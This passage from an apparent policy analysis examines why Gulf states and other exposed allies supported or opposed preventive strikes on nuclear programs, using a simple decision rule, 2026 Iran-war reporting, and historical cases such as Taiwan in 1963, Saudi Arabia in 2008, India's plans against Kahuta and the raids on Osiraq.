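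Qatar, like Oman, had mediated between Iran and the United States, kept up good relations with Tehran, lobbied against an attack and said that it would not take part. But Qatar hosted the American base at Al Udeid, and Iran fired at least 13 times as much at Qatar as at Oman. Jordan lies farther from Iran than the Gulf states do, but Iran fired on it too, mostly at an air base with American forces. Hosting an American base therefore probably raised a country's risk much more than opposing the war lowered it.

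The comparison is imperfect because Qatar also had a gas industry that Iran could threaten to restrain Israel, as it did after the bombing of South Pars. Oman had nothing of comparable value.

Good relations with Iran may have helped even states that hosted American forces. The UAE, which reportedly stayed out of the January lobbying and was close to Israel, faced nearly three times as much fire as Saudi Arabia in Anadolu's count. The three states that reportedly lobbied received only about 22 percent of everything fired at the six GCC states. The lobbying itself may not have protected them, since good relations could have led a government to lobby against an attack on Iran and also led Iran to fire less at that country. Long War Journal attributed the pattern of attacks on the UAE to the country's economic and logistical importance.

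Qatar would probably have had to close Al Udeid before the war for Iran to consider it as neutral as Oman. Closing the base would have meant giving up the American forces that helped defend Qatar. Those forces also made it a target, but a government that feared abandonment had good reason to keep them.

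## Did being attacked turn the Gulf states into supporters of the war?

For some weeks in March 2026, several Gulf governments that had not wanted the war urged Washington not to end it too soon. At least two of them also bombed Iran in secret, according to officials who spoke to journalists. After the April ceasefire they gradually went back to asking for restraint. On November 9 Trump held off on new strikes after appeals from five of the six Gulf states, but by November 18 American forces had hit Iranian territory again.

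The decision rule explains part of this. Another strike on Iran adds little risk for a state already under attack, but after a truce it could restart the attacks. Yet Iran mostly stopped firing at the Gulf once the United States stopped bombing Iran, so the governments that wanted the campaign to continue in March were accepting more weeks of attacks.

### Asking Washington not to stop

In the third week of the war, three Gulf sources told Reuters that the region's leaders feared Iran would survive still able to threaten their oil. Many Gulf states were urging the United States to keep fighting until it had significantly weakened Iran's forces, according to Ynet's *'Iran became an enemy'*, which drew on the Reuters reporting.

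Abdulaziz Sager, chairman of the Gulf Research Center in Saudi Arabia, described the change as a response to being attacked. "At first we defended them and opposed the war," he said of the Iranians, but once they began striking the Gulf, "they became an enemy." He also feared that if the Americans left before finishing, "we'll be left to confront Iran on our own."

The Gulf states also wanted the bombing to reduce a different danger. Before the war the danger was mostly a future nuclear weapon, but in March it was the missiles and drones that Iran was already firing and its control over the Strait of Hormuz. Bernard Haykel, a historian of the region at Princeton, said that Iran's closure of the strait had shown the Gulf a "fundamentally different threat." In the rule, H now stood for the harm of living beside an Iran that could close the strait at will, and q for how much continued bombing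 would reduce the chance of that harm.

Cook, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made the economic version of this argument about two weeks later. The Gulf states have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on attracting foreign workers, tourists, banks and data centers, which will not come to cities within range of Iranian missiles. Leaders who had not wanted the war therefore needed Trump to win it. Cook wrote that they had advised him against ending the attacks early. He concluded that Iran had miscalculated by attacking the Gulf states in the hope that they would restrain Washington.

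This evidence may overstate how much the attacks changed Gulf positions. American officials had a motive to exaggerate Gulf support, because Trump wanted to show that the region backed his war and Washington was pressing the Gulf states to join it. Sager knew how governments were thinking but did not speak for one. Saudi Arabia may also have supported the war before Iran attacked it. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Saudi crown prince had privately urged Trump to attack in the weeks before the war.

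Gulf governments that wanted the Americans to continue did not necessarily want to join them. Fawaz Gerges of the London School of Economics told Reuters that the Gulf states would add little to American power by joining but would expose themselves to much more retaliation. The Stimson Center described a fear that striking back would provoke attacks on desalination plants, which supply much of the region's drinking water. Another American raid might add almost nothing to a Gulf state's danger, while a raid by its own aircraft could lead Iran to single it out. Regional sources told Reuters that only a collective response would prevent this, but by then the six governments had held just one joint meeting, by video.

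### Which Gulf states bombed Iran?

On May 11 the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had secretly attacked Iran (summarized in i24NEWS, *UAE secretly carried out strikes on Iran's Lavan Island oil refinery*). One target was an oil refinery on Lavan Island, where a fire shut down much of the plant's capacity for months. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, dates the Lavan attack to April 8, as the ceasefire was about to take effect.

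A second Journal report, on May 29, described a much larger campaign. Emirati aircraft carried out dozens of strikes, from the first days of the war until the day after the ceasefire announcement, with intelligence from the United States and Israel (Aydogan, 2026, *UAE conducted dozens of airstrikes against Iran during weeks-long war*). JNS lists the port of Bandar Abbas, two islands in the strait and a petrochemical complex among the other targets. If the Journal's dates are right, the UAE was already bombing Iran in mid-March, when a senior Emirati official said the country had chosen restraint.

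Saudi Arabia's strikes came to light on May 12 in Reuters' *Saudi Arabia launched covert attacks on Iran as regional war widened*. Two Western and two Iranian officials said the Saudi air force had carried out numerous strikes in retaliation for attacks on the kingdom. The Western officials dated them to late March, though RANE's summary of the same report says mid-March. Reuters could not confirm what the aircraft hit.

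Neither government confirmed the reports. The Emirati foreign ministry declined to comment but pointed to its earlier statements about a right to respond with force, and a Saudi official avoided the question. Schmitt and Nereim's *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran* cites two current American officials and one former one as further sources for both sets of strikes. Iranian officials also described the Saudi attacks, so it would be surprising if the reports were wrong about the basic facts.

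The two countries seem to have wanted different things from their strikes. Saudi Arabia told Iran about its attacks, threatened more and negotiated. Reuters reports that this led to an informal understanding to de-escalate in the week before the general ceasefire. Missile and drone attacks on the kingdom fell from more than 105 between March 25 and 31 (about 15 a day) to just over 25 between April 1 and 6 (about four a day). Western sources thought the later ones came from Iraq. The drop doesn't prove that the strikes worked, because Iran was also moving toward a wider truce, and another 47 missiles and drones came on April 7 and 8.

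The rule can describe a strike of this kind if r can be negative. Suppose a raid does nothing to reduce the long-term threat, so q is zero, but lowers the chance of further attacks by 0.2, so r is -0.2. With C at 120, the state gains 24. A government might therefore bomb Iran to get out of the war sooner.

The UAE was fighting alongside Israel and attacking Iran's energy industry. According to Fakti's *UAE Conducts Dozens of Secret Airstrikes on Iran* (2026), Saudi Arabia complained to Washington in early April that these attacks made Iranian retaliation against the region's energy plants more likely, and asked it to restrain Abu Dhabi. The Emirati president, Mohammed bin Zayed, was unhappy that the Saudi crown prince had refused to join a coordinated campaign. Saudi Arabia objected to Emirati strikes for fear of retaliation, just as frontline states object to American ones. Its fear was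 reasonable, because after the Lavan attack Iran fired at Kuwait as well as the UAE.

Bahrain and Kuwait, two smaller states, reportedly joined in during July, when the United States and Iran were fighting again. Gokmen (2026), in *Report says Bahrain, Kuwait carried out strikes inside Iran earlier this month*, cites another Wall Street Journal report that both had bombed drone and missile stores with Emirati intelligence and air cover. Al Bawaba's *Kuwait denies reports of joining the US in bombing Iran* (2026) reports Kuwait's denial. The evidence for these strikes is weaker than the evidence about March because it comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

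On July 29 Saudi Arabia announced that it had struck Iran-backed militias in Iraq, in coordination with the American military, after drone attacks on its oil facilities (Toumi, 2026, *Saudi Arabia Launches Precision Strikes on Iran-Backed Militias in Iraq*). It called the strikes self-defense and said it did not seek escalation (Borbon, 2026, *Saudi Arabia says it does not seek escalation*). A day later Gulf officials blamed the drone attacks on the Houthis rather than Iran (Reuters, 2026, *Houthis behind Saudi oil facility strikes launched from Iraq, Gulf officials say*). They may well have been right, and blaming the Houthis also spared Riyadh from having to retaliate against Iran itself.

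| State | Reported action | When | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Dozens of air strikes on Iran | Early in the war to April | No comment, but asserted a right to respond |
| Saudi Arabia | Numerous air strikes on Iran | Late March | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Saudi Arabia | Strikes on militias in Iraq | July | Announced openly |
| Bahrain | Air strikes on Iran | July | – |
| Kuwait | Air strikes on Iran | July | Denied |

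People familiar with the July strikes told the Journal that Oman and Qatar had shown little willingness to confront Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets to strike Iran this month*. They said Saudi Arabia was reassessing its position after its earlier strikes.

### The truce and the summer fighting

The UAE had been the most aggressive of the six, but not for long. By early May, about a month after the ceasefire, Mohammed bin Zayed was among the leaders who phoned Trump to urge a peace deal, Fakti reports. In June senior Emirati and Iranian security officials met face to face for the first time since the war began, according to Press TV's *Iran, UAE officials hold first ‘face-to-face meeting’ since war* (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which had an interest in showing that its neighbors were reengaging with it.

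The United States and Iran said in mid-June that they had reached a deal to end the war and reopen the strait. The deal gave the Gulf states the quiet they wanted but not the weakened Iran some of them had asked for in March. *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that Gulf sources considered Iran undefeated and still able to threaten them, and that their confidence in American protection was badly shaken.

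The calm lasted about three weeks. On July 8 Trump declared that the ceasefire was over. American aircraft then bombed Iran for 13 consecutive nights. Iran hit Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, and the Houthis attacked Saudi tankers in the Red Sea. The Gulf states all wanted the strait open but disagreed about how to open it, according to *Gulf unity frays as Iran war tests Hormuz strategy* (Ben Ari, 2026). Some favored a harder line against Tehran, while others cared mainly about getting ships moving again. Their interests differed because some could export energy without using the strait, and some had suffered much more economic damage than others.

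The quarrel had spread beyond the war. The UAE had left the oil producers' group OPEC in April, which angered Saudi Arabia, and one Arab diplomat from outside the Gulf called the GCC "nonfunctional." Even so, Ben Ari described some relief in the region when the Americans stopped bombing for two nights in late July. By September 2, however, Iran was again hitting Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan as its fighting with the United States expanded, according to Vujanovic (2026), in *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region*.

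### Five governments ask Trump to hold off

By the end of October, Trump was again talking about finishing the job in Iran, and Gulf officials were openly worried. At the Manama Dialogue, a security conference in Bahrain, the Emirati presidential adviser Anwar Gargash said his country was "clearly seeking a political off-ramp." The GCC's secretary-general, Jasem AlBudaiwi, said its members had not sought the war. Mohammed al-Basha of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, said he had not heard "a single Gulf official or civilian" support renewed strikes. NDTV carried these remarks in a syndicated report on November 2.

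The Gulf states had good reasons to fear another round of fighting. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered his commanders to prepare immediate counterstrikes and to answer any attack "without geographic limitations." Western officials believed that Iran could still make enough missiles and drones to replenish its stocks. The Gulf states were short of interceptors, and the United States and Israel were putting their own supplies first. The International Monetary Fund expected the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, and the economies of Qatar and Kuwait to shrink more.

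On November 9 Trump said he would hold off on new strikes for now but keep up the naval blockade of Iran. He named the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait as countries that preferred to avoid further attacks, according to Khaleej Times' *What Trump's decision to halt attacks but maintain Iran blockade* (2026). He had also been talking to Qatar's prime minister, who was trying to negotiate an end to the war. Oman was not on the list, though it had opposed the war from the beginning.

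It is hard to know how much the appeals mattered. A week earlier, the news site Axios had reported that Trump had told Israel's prime minister he wanted to give diplomacy more time. Oil was just under $110 a barrel, up about 80 percent since the start of the year, and Trump's party had just done badly in the midterm elections. He might have wanted to wait anyway and found it convenient to call the delay a favor to his allies. Still, the Emirati and Saudi leaders whose aircraft had bombed Iran that spring were now on a list of governments asking for restraint. Gargash's remarks in Manama make Trump's description of the Emirati position believable.

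The restraint lasted nine days at most. *Middle East war* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 18 Iran fired drones at an American air base in Kuwait and launched several attacks on Bahrain, apparently in retaliation for an American strike on Qeshm Island. Kuwait and Bahrain had both asked Trump not to attack. Their appeal may still have had some effect, since the strike on Qeshm was much smaller than the offensive they had feared.

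By December 2, Trump was saying that Washington no longer sought an agreement with Iran, and Israel was pressing for new military action, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026). Saudi Arabia had just signed a defense cooperation agreement with Qatar and was fighting the Houthis again. The Saudi-led coalition said it had destroyed two missile launchers, while Houthi media reported Saudi strikes on several Yemeni cities.

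### Why their position changed twice

In the earlier worked example, the frontline state already under attack favored a strike by 40 to 6, but that strike was one more raid in the middle of a war. In March the Gulf states were advising on whether the whole American campaign should continue, and ending it might also have ended the attacks on them.

The relevant r is therefore the chance that Iran keeps attacking if the campaign goes on, minus the chance that it keeps attacking if the Americans stop. Suppose Iran is certain to keep attacking if the campaign goes on. If a government puts the chance of attacks continuing after the Americans stop at 0.8, r is only 0.2. With the same figures for q, H and C, it compares a benefit of 40 with a harm of 24 and wants the war to go on. If it puts that chance at 0.3, r is 0.7 and the harm is 84, so it wants the war to end. With these figures, a government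 wants the war to go on whenever it puts that chance above two thirds.

Sager's fear of being left alone with Iran is therefore part of this explanation, not an alternative to it. A leader who expected Iran to keep threatening the Gulf after an American withdrawal had little to gain from an early peace. But Iran largely held its fire during the ceasefire. By the counts given earlier, it fired only about 30 more missiles and drones at the UAE between April 9 and early June. After that, it was much harder to argue that Iran would attack whatever Washington did, and the Emirati president asked for a deal.

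However, the Gulf states may have lost faith in the bombing. Western intelligence assessments in June indicated that Iran still had about three quarters of its prewar munitions. If a government's estimate of q fell from 0.4 to 0.05, its expected benefit would fall from 40 to 5. It would then oppose even one more raid in the middle of a bombardment, because the expected benefit of 5 would be smaller than the expected harm of 6. Fear of abandonment would not change that, because there is little point in keeping an ally in a war that isn't removing the threat.

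The fighting in July doesn't settle much between these two explanations, because both predict caution that month. Bahrain and Kuwait were under regular attack again, so if the missiles alone had changed minds in March, both states should have wanted the Americans to keep bombing. Their reported strikes show that they wanted to punish or deter Iran, but not that they wanted a longer American campaign, and the relief in the region when the bombing paused suggests that they didn't. Iran's attacks in July also followed American strikes closely enough that a neighbor could expect them to stop if the strikes did, so r was probably high as well.

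Anger explains less than Sager's words suggest. It fits the UAE's secret strikes, since Iran hit the UAE hardest and the UAE hit back most often, but it does not explain why the UAE then asked for peace. Gulf officials said in the Journal's May 11 report that the war had led the UAE to see Iran as a "rogue actor" bent on undermining its economic model (Hernandez, 2026, *UAE has been launching secret attacks on Iran amid US-Israeli war*). So its opinion of Iran had already hardened when it was urging Trump to make a deal. Some of the anger was also directed at Washington. Hasan Alhasan of the International Institute for Strategic Studies spoke in November of widespread disappointment with an ally that had put Israel's defense ahead of the Gulf's.

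The shortage of interceptors alone can't explain the reversal, because the Gulf states were probably running short in late March as well. A shortage gives a state already under attack more reason to want someone to destroy the launchers, but during a truce it gives the state more reason not to provoke a new attack. In November the shortage raised C when r was high, so it probably strengthened the case for restraint.

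The six governments' positions varied. Oman never seems to have wanted the war to continue. Cook included the Qataris among those who advised Trump against stopping early, but Qatar reportedly kept out of the fighting and later led the mediation. Saudi Arabia, unlike most of its neighbors, could still export oil through the Red Sea in the spring, so it had less to gain from forcing Hormuz open and more to lose if Iran's allies closed the Red Sea route. The UAE fits the rule best, because it went from refusing the use of its territory to bombing Iran and then to asking for a deal within about three months.

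## When do exposed states ask for a strike instead?

Some Gulf states were already under fire when they urged Washington in March 2026 to keep bombing Iran. Other exposed governments have asked for or planned strikes when they were not under fire. Taiwan proposed raids on China's nuclear sites in 1963. Saudi Arabia's king reportedly urged the United States to attack Iran in 2008, and according to later accounts, Indian leaders prepared to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s.

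The decision rule can accommodate these cases, because a state with a large enough H, or a small enough r or C, should favor an attack. But the rule explains something only if supporters differ from opponents in a way that an outsider can check without first knowing which side they took. The difference that fits the cases best is whether a government already expected to fight the target state, though it doesn't fit all of them, and the evidence for several is poor.

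### Taiwan's offer of commandos

China's Nationalist government lost the civil war in 1949, retreated to Taiwan and still hoped to return. In September 1963, about a year before China's first nuclear test, Chiang Ching-kuo visited Washington at the invitation of the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He was the son of Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, and ran its security services. Drawing on declassified American records, Burr and Richelson (2000) write in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that Chiang Ching-kuo brought up attacks on China's nuclear facilities several times during the visit.

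On September 10 Chiang met McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. According to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963), Chiang said the Nationalists had located missile sites and atomic installations on the mainland and wanted to work with the United States to remove them. His government would take "full political responsibility" and expected only transportation and technical assistance. He also proposed coastal raids and airdrops by teams that would grow in three stages, six months apart.

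Unlike a free-rider, Chiang offered to supply the soldiers and take the blame, so he almost certainly wanted the raids. It is less clear that the bomb was his reason. Burr and Richelson infer that he feared a nuclear-armed China would end any hope of a return to the mainland. But he had come to ask for help with a much broader campaign of infiltration, which he told Bundy was meant to weaken the Communist government and eventually overthrow it. He also mentioned Kennedy's public remarks about the danger from China, and he may have stressed the nuclear sites because they were the part of his program most likely to interest Washington.

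Chiang's calculation differed because he also wanted Beijing's government to collapse, whereas Gulf leaders in 2026 counted the possible collapse of Iran's government among the harms of war. If the state in the Gulf example gained 200 from a collapse instead of losing 200, a 0.1 rise in the probability of collapse would be worth 20 to it. It might then support a raid that barely slowed the nuclear program.

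Chiang also had little peace with China to lose. Taiwan and China had already gone through two crises over offshore islands, in 1954–55 and 1958, and the United States had deployed nuclear weapons to Taiwan. Beijing already had ample reason to attack, so a commando raid might not have raised the risk by much. Chiang could also hope that the Americans would help him if the raid did provoke an attack.

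In this case, the distant power feared retaliation more than the exposed state did. Bundy told Chiang that the United States was "very interested" in delaying China's nuclear program but did not want to trigger a major conflict. The Soviet Union and China had fallen out, and Bundy thought a major attack on the mainland could bring them back together. He said the United States might never be able to take major action without risking Soviet intervention. Chiang's father was sure that the Soviets would stay out if the Nationalists acted now.

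China could not reach the United States in 1963, but the Soviet Union could. In the earlier table, the striking power gains 9 from the attack. A 1 percent chance of a war in which it lost 1,000 would subtract 10, so it would oppose the strike.

Kennedy met Chiang the next day and doubted that the plan would work. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to sites as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting down their planes. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy wanted better intelligence first, to avoid a repeat of the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba.

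He had good reason to be careful. American analysts suspected that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but the plant there was for making a uranium compound, and China was building its reactor at Jiuquan. The bomb that China tested on October 16, 1964, used enriched uranium. A raid on Baotou might still have slowed that bomb by accident, since the compound was used in enrichment.

Chiang and the CIA's director agreed to set up a joint group to study raids, though its work is unknown. After the visit, American officials paid more attention to covert and paramilitary options. But Washington feared that its exposed ally would draw it into a conflict, and the CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963) record that Chiang went home understanding that the United States would not support "any abrupt move" to retake the mainland by force.

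By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a preemptive strike, according to the National Security Archive. Burr and Richelson point out that Johnson was campaigning for election and that the Soviets had shown no interest in joint action. A State Department study had also concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. In the rule's terms, the study put H much lower than Kennedy had assumed.

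### "Cut off the head of the snake"

The best-known evidence that a Gulf ruler wanted Iran bombed is an April 20, 2008 cable from the American embassy in Riyadh, which WikiLeaks released in 2010. General David Petraeus and Ryan Crocker, the American ambassador to Iraq, had met King Abdullah and his senior princes a few days earlier. The cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), mentions the king's "frequent exhortations to the US to attack Iran" and so end its nuclear weapons program, and includes the line "He told you to cut off the head of the snake."

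The king's words come from Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi ambassador to Washington, who recalled them for an American diplomat on April 17, and not from the embassy's own notes of what the king said. Crocker and Petraeus reviewed and cleared the cable, which gives the account some support. But in the same cable, the Saudi foreign minister, Saud al-Faisal, called instead for much harsher sanctions, including a travel ban and tighter limits on bank lending, although he didn't want to rule out military pressure. The head of Saudi intelligence agreed with him on sanctions. So it is safer to say that the king reportedly wanted an attack than that Saudi Arabia did.

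The king urged the attack at a meeting where Crocker and Petraeus had come to ask for help with Iraq, and he refused to send an ambassador to Baghdad for the time being. Urging the Americans to attack Iran required nothing of him, whereas an embassy in Baghdad would have put Saudi diplomats in danger. He may have meant what he said, and he may also have been telling the Americans, as he turned them down, that Iran was the real problem and was theirs to solve.

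Deccan Herald's *Embarrassed silence in Gulf over WikiLeaks on Iran* reports that Saudi Arabia had not publicly called for an attack. After the leak, a Saudi commentator close to royal circles dismissed the cable and said the king had always opposed war in the region, according to Ahram Online's *WikiLeaks*.

Other leaked cables revealed similar gaps between private and public positions, as well as disagreements among the Gulf rulers. Molavi's *U.S. cables "wiki-leaked" show Gulf hawkish on Iran* recounts that Mohammed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, suggested American strikes on Iran as early as 2005. Bahrain's king stated the decision rule directly when he told Petraeus in 2009 that letting the program continue was more dangerous than stopping it. The ruler of Dubai, Abu Dhabi's partner in the UAE, reportedly did not share these views. Oman's sultan dismissed Iran's threats to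 close the Strait of Hormuz as posturing, but he was also the least concerned about the nuclear program. A ruler who expects little retaliation still has no reason to want a strike if he sees little benefit in it.

Rulers who wanted an attack and rulers who dreaded it both had reason to oppose it publicly or say nothing, because they wanted to avoid provoking Iran. Suppose every government that really opposes a strike says so publicly, and 90 percent of those that want one also claim to oppose it. If an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to want or oppose a strike, hearing it publicly oppose one should raise the observer's estimate that it is sincere from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

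Private statements are often more candid, but they are also meant for an audience. Soon after the leak, Pipes doubted the near-universal view that the cables revealed the real policies of the Saudis and others. A ruler who doesn't expect the Americans to attack can safely urge them to, perhaps to please them or to make sanctions look like the moderate choice.

Better evidence would be an offer that required a sacrifice from the government. Saudi Arabia could have promised the use of its airspace, money for the campaign, or extra oil to replace Iran's exports. The cable records no such offer, whereas Chiang offered his own soldiers. Papers that Saudi officials wrote only for each other would also help, since they would not be meant to influence the Americans. So would a record of what the king said when an attack seemed close, because a ruler who had been calling for one only for effect would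 then have a strong reason to stop.

By that last standard, the Saudi lobbying and the messages to Tehran in January 2026 are better evidence than the 2008 cable, because Trump was openly threatening to attack. But the Washington Post reported that the crown prince later urged Trump to attack, which suggests that the prince either changed his mind or told different people different things. The Emirates' absence from the January lobbying is even weaker evidence, since governments stay silent for many reasons.

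### India and the Kahuta plant

India's case is different because India would have carried out the strike and faced the retaliation itself, rather than leaving an ally to face it. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, as did her son Rajiv as prime minister in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi reportedly approved plans for an attack that India called off at the last minute.

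This account is much less well supported than the one of Chiang's visit. Fuhrmann relies on books published between 2005 and 2008, about two decades after the events, and cites no Indian order or minutes of a meeting. He cites only Bharat Karnad's *India's Nuclear Policy* for the last-minute cancellation. Indian officers plausibly studied a raid, since armed forces study many operations they never carry out. The claim that a prime minister approved one is much stronger and needs better evidence.

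Fuhrmann thinks a war was possible, and perhaps likely, if India had bombed Kahuta. He writes that Pakistani officials considered attacking nuclear installations in India during the 1984 crisis, a claim that also appears in a later book. An attack on a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the surrounding area, so India might have faced contaminated land as well as the damage from a war.

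One reason he reports for stopping the raid is that Indian officials feared "the international community would condemn us." He doesn't cite fear of reprisal. The officials may have worried more about Pakistani bombs than about criticism at the United Nations and found the diplomatic reason easier to admit, but it's hard to know without records from the time.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Each gave up the option of such an attack in return for protection from one, a sensible trade for two exposed countries. Because both governments gave something up, the agreement is better evidence that they took the danger to their own sites seriously than decades-old recollections are. It doesn't show why India held back in 1984, since Indian leaders may have come to see the danger more clearly in the years between.

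### Two states that attacked Osiraq

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, although both countries could reach it with their own weapons. After the 1981 raid Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and brought about "another Holocaust." A loss of that size would outweigh any ordinary retaliation. Retaliation was also less likely because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Libya wanted to respond by attacking Israel's own reactor at Dimona, but Fuhrmann says that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Both the Iraqi and Syrian programs depended on one main facility, which made q high. Israel also didn't need anyone's permission. In 2007 its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush decided against it for fear of "severe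 blowback," and Israel bombed the reactor itself.

Iran attacked the Osiraq reactor before Israel did, though it had shown no interest when Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1977. Within days of Iraq's invasion of Iran on September 22, 1980, Iranian jets hit the reactor on their way home from another raid, causing minor damage. The decision rule predicts this change, because an attack in 1977 might have started a war with Iraq, and by late September 1980 the two countries were already at war.

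The war is a more likely explanation for Iran's strike on the reactor than its change of government. The 1979 revolution had replaced the shah with Ayatollah Khomeini, and the new leaders might have been more willing to attack Iraq even in peacetime, but they struck the reactor only after Iraq had invaded.

### Does fear of retaliation deter attacks?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then tested statistically which factors made this more likely when the target did not yet have nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) described the work as the first large statistical study of the subject.

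States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had fought it before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed from their own. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter them, and apparently concern about international condemnation did not either. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states accept substantial consequences if they see a particular country's bomb as a serious enough threat.

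Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures for past conflict, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. The estimate is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably makes an attack more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Rerunning the code does not test whether the original researchers chose and classified the cases well.

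The finding about retaliation doesn't contradict the explanation of why frontline states object, because Fuhrmann and Kreps tested only whether retaliation deters the state that would carry out the attack. Whether a third country objects because the retaliation would land on it is a separate question. Their data set covers attacks and plans to attack, so it doesn't include requests from Seoul or Riyadh that Washington hold back. The study therefore can't show whether exposed allies oppose strikes, or whether their opposition works.

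The study counts serious consideration of a strike as well as actual attacks. A government that plans a strike and drops it for fear of retaliation has still considered one, so the results could show little effect from that fear even where it prevented an attack. Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. He also says that South Korea seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991, though he gives no details. If that is right, a South Korean government considered bombing the same site that Kim Young-sam later claimed to have stopped the United States from bombing.

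Exposure is also hard to separate from the other factors. Two countries that have fought before often have weapons within range of each other, so the states most afraid of a rival's bomb tend to be those the rival can already hurt. An index of military strength would not capture whether a thousand guns are near a capital or at the other end of the country, a difference that was crucial for Seoul.

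### What separates supporters from opponents?

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might make a state more willing to support a strike. Some entries are judgments, and a dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | Leaders saw the bomb as an existential threat | Target could already do heavy damage | Good defenses | Could strike alone | War likely anyway | Position |
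|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1963 | To their hope of return | – | American protection | No | Yes | Asked for help with raids |
| Iran, 1977 | – | – | – | – | No | Declined joint strikes |
| Iran, 1980 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Already at war | Struck |
| Israel, 1981 | Yes | Limited by Iraq's other war | – | Yes | – | Struck |
| India, 1982–87 | – | Yes | – | Sought Israeli help | During crises | Reportedly planned, then held back |
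| South Korea, 1994 | – | Yes | Weak against artillery | No | Feared, but avoidable | Opposed, by Kim's account |
| Saudi Arabia, 2008 | – | Yes | – | No | No | King reportedly urged a strike |
| Gulf states, January 2026 | Not soon | Yes | Partial | No | No | At least three lobbied against |

Of the possible explanations, the expectation of war best fits the cases. Taiwan was in an unfinished civil war, and Iran attacked Iraq's reactor only once the two countries were fighting. South Korea in 1994 and the Gulf states in January 2026, which opposed strikes, still had peace to preserve. The main exception is Saudi Arabia in 2008, when the king reportedly wanted an attack on Iran although his country was not on the verge of war. Israel in 1981 is difficult to classify because it had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 but was not fighting it then.

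The target's existing ability to retaliate predicts a state's position less well than the opening argument might suggest. It fits Israel and South Korea, but Iranian missiles could already reach Saudi Arabia in 2008, and India faced a neighbor that could bomb its reactors. A state may still risk heavy retaliation if the alternative seems worse. Begin thought an Iraqi bomb could destroy Israel, whereas South Korea's defense minister feared in 1994 that a war could destroy his country, so for him the retaliation could be as bad as anything the weapon might do.

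Whether a government can strike alone explains how it acts on its preference better than it explains the preference itself. Israel could bomb a reactor itself after Bush refused to, while Chiang had to keep asking. Being able to act alone might still make a state more hawkish, since it can choose the timing and doesn't have to trust an ally to stay until the end. Defenses are the hardest condition to judge. The rule predicts that they matter, but these cases barely test that prediction because the record for most of them contains so little about defenses.

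Leaders may matter more than any of the five. Volpe (2018) reviews a study in which the political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that leaders facing the same kind of nuclear threat do not all consider preventive war, because their beliefs about nuclear weapons differ. The Saudi change between 2008 and 2026 fits her argument, since a different man was making the decisions. But by then Iran was weaker and the Saudi economy had more to lose, which could also explain the change. The United States in 1963–64 is a slightly better example. Bundy served both Kennedy and Johnson and remained attracted to the use of force, but the policy became more cautious under Johnson. The election and the Soviet refusal to cooperate could also explain that caution.

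Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only eight rows, two of them about the same country. Only four rows, those for Taiwan, Israel, India and Saudi Arabia, describe states that sought or carried out a strike outside an ongoing war with the target. If Indian records showed that Indira Gandhi never approved a raid, and Saudi records showed that King Abdullah did not mean his request seriously, only Taiwan and Israel would remain.

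## What can a frontline state do to stop a strike?

A frontline state that opposes a strike can withhold bases, airspace or troops that the striking power needs, or try to change that power's mind by lobbying or mediating. It can also invoke a right to consultation or promise the target state that it will stay out. A rich power that is determined to strike can get around all of these measures, often by launching from somewhere else. Objections are most effective when the striking power needs the objecting state or already has doubts about the strike.

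### What each means denies the striking power

A frontline state can deny the attacker runways, fuel and short routes by closing its bases and airspace. The attacker can use ships, long-range aircraft or bases in another country instead, but its campaign will probably be smaller or slower. Refusal therefore tends to reduce q in the decision rule, which is how much the strike lowers the chance that the target gets the weapon, but it may not prevent the attack.

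A refusal can leave the frontline state worse off. Suppose that in the opening worked example it lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3. The striking power still weighs a gain of 9 against a loss of 3, and would hold back only if q fell below 0.1. The frontline state now loses 30 instead of the 20 it would have lost from the full strike, because it suffers the same retaliation but the strike prevents less. On these figures, a refusal is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping the strike, or if the target state retaliates less in return.

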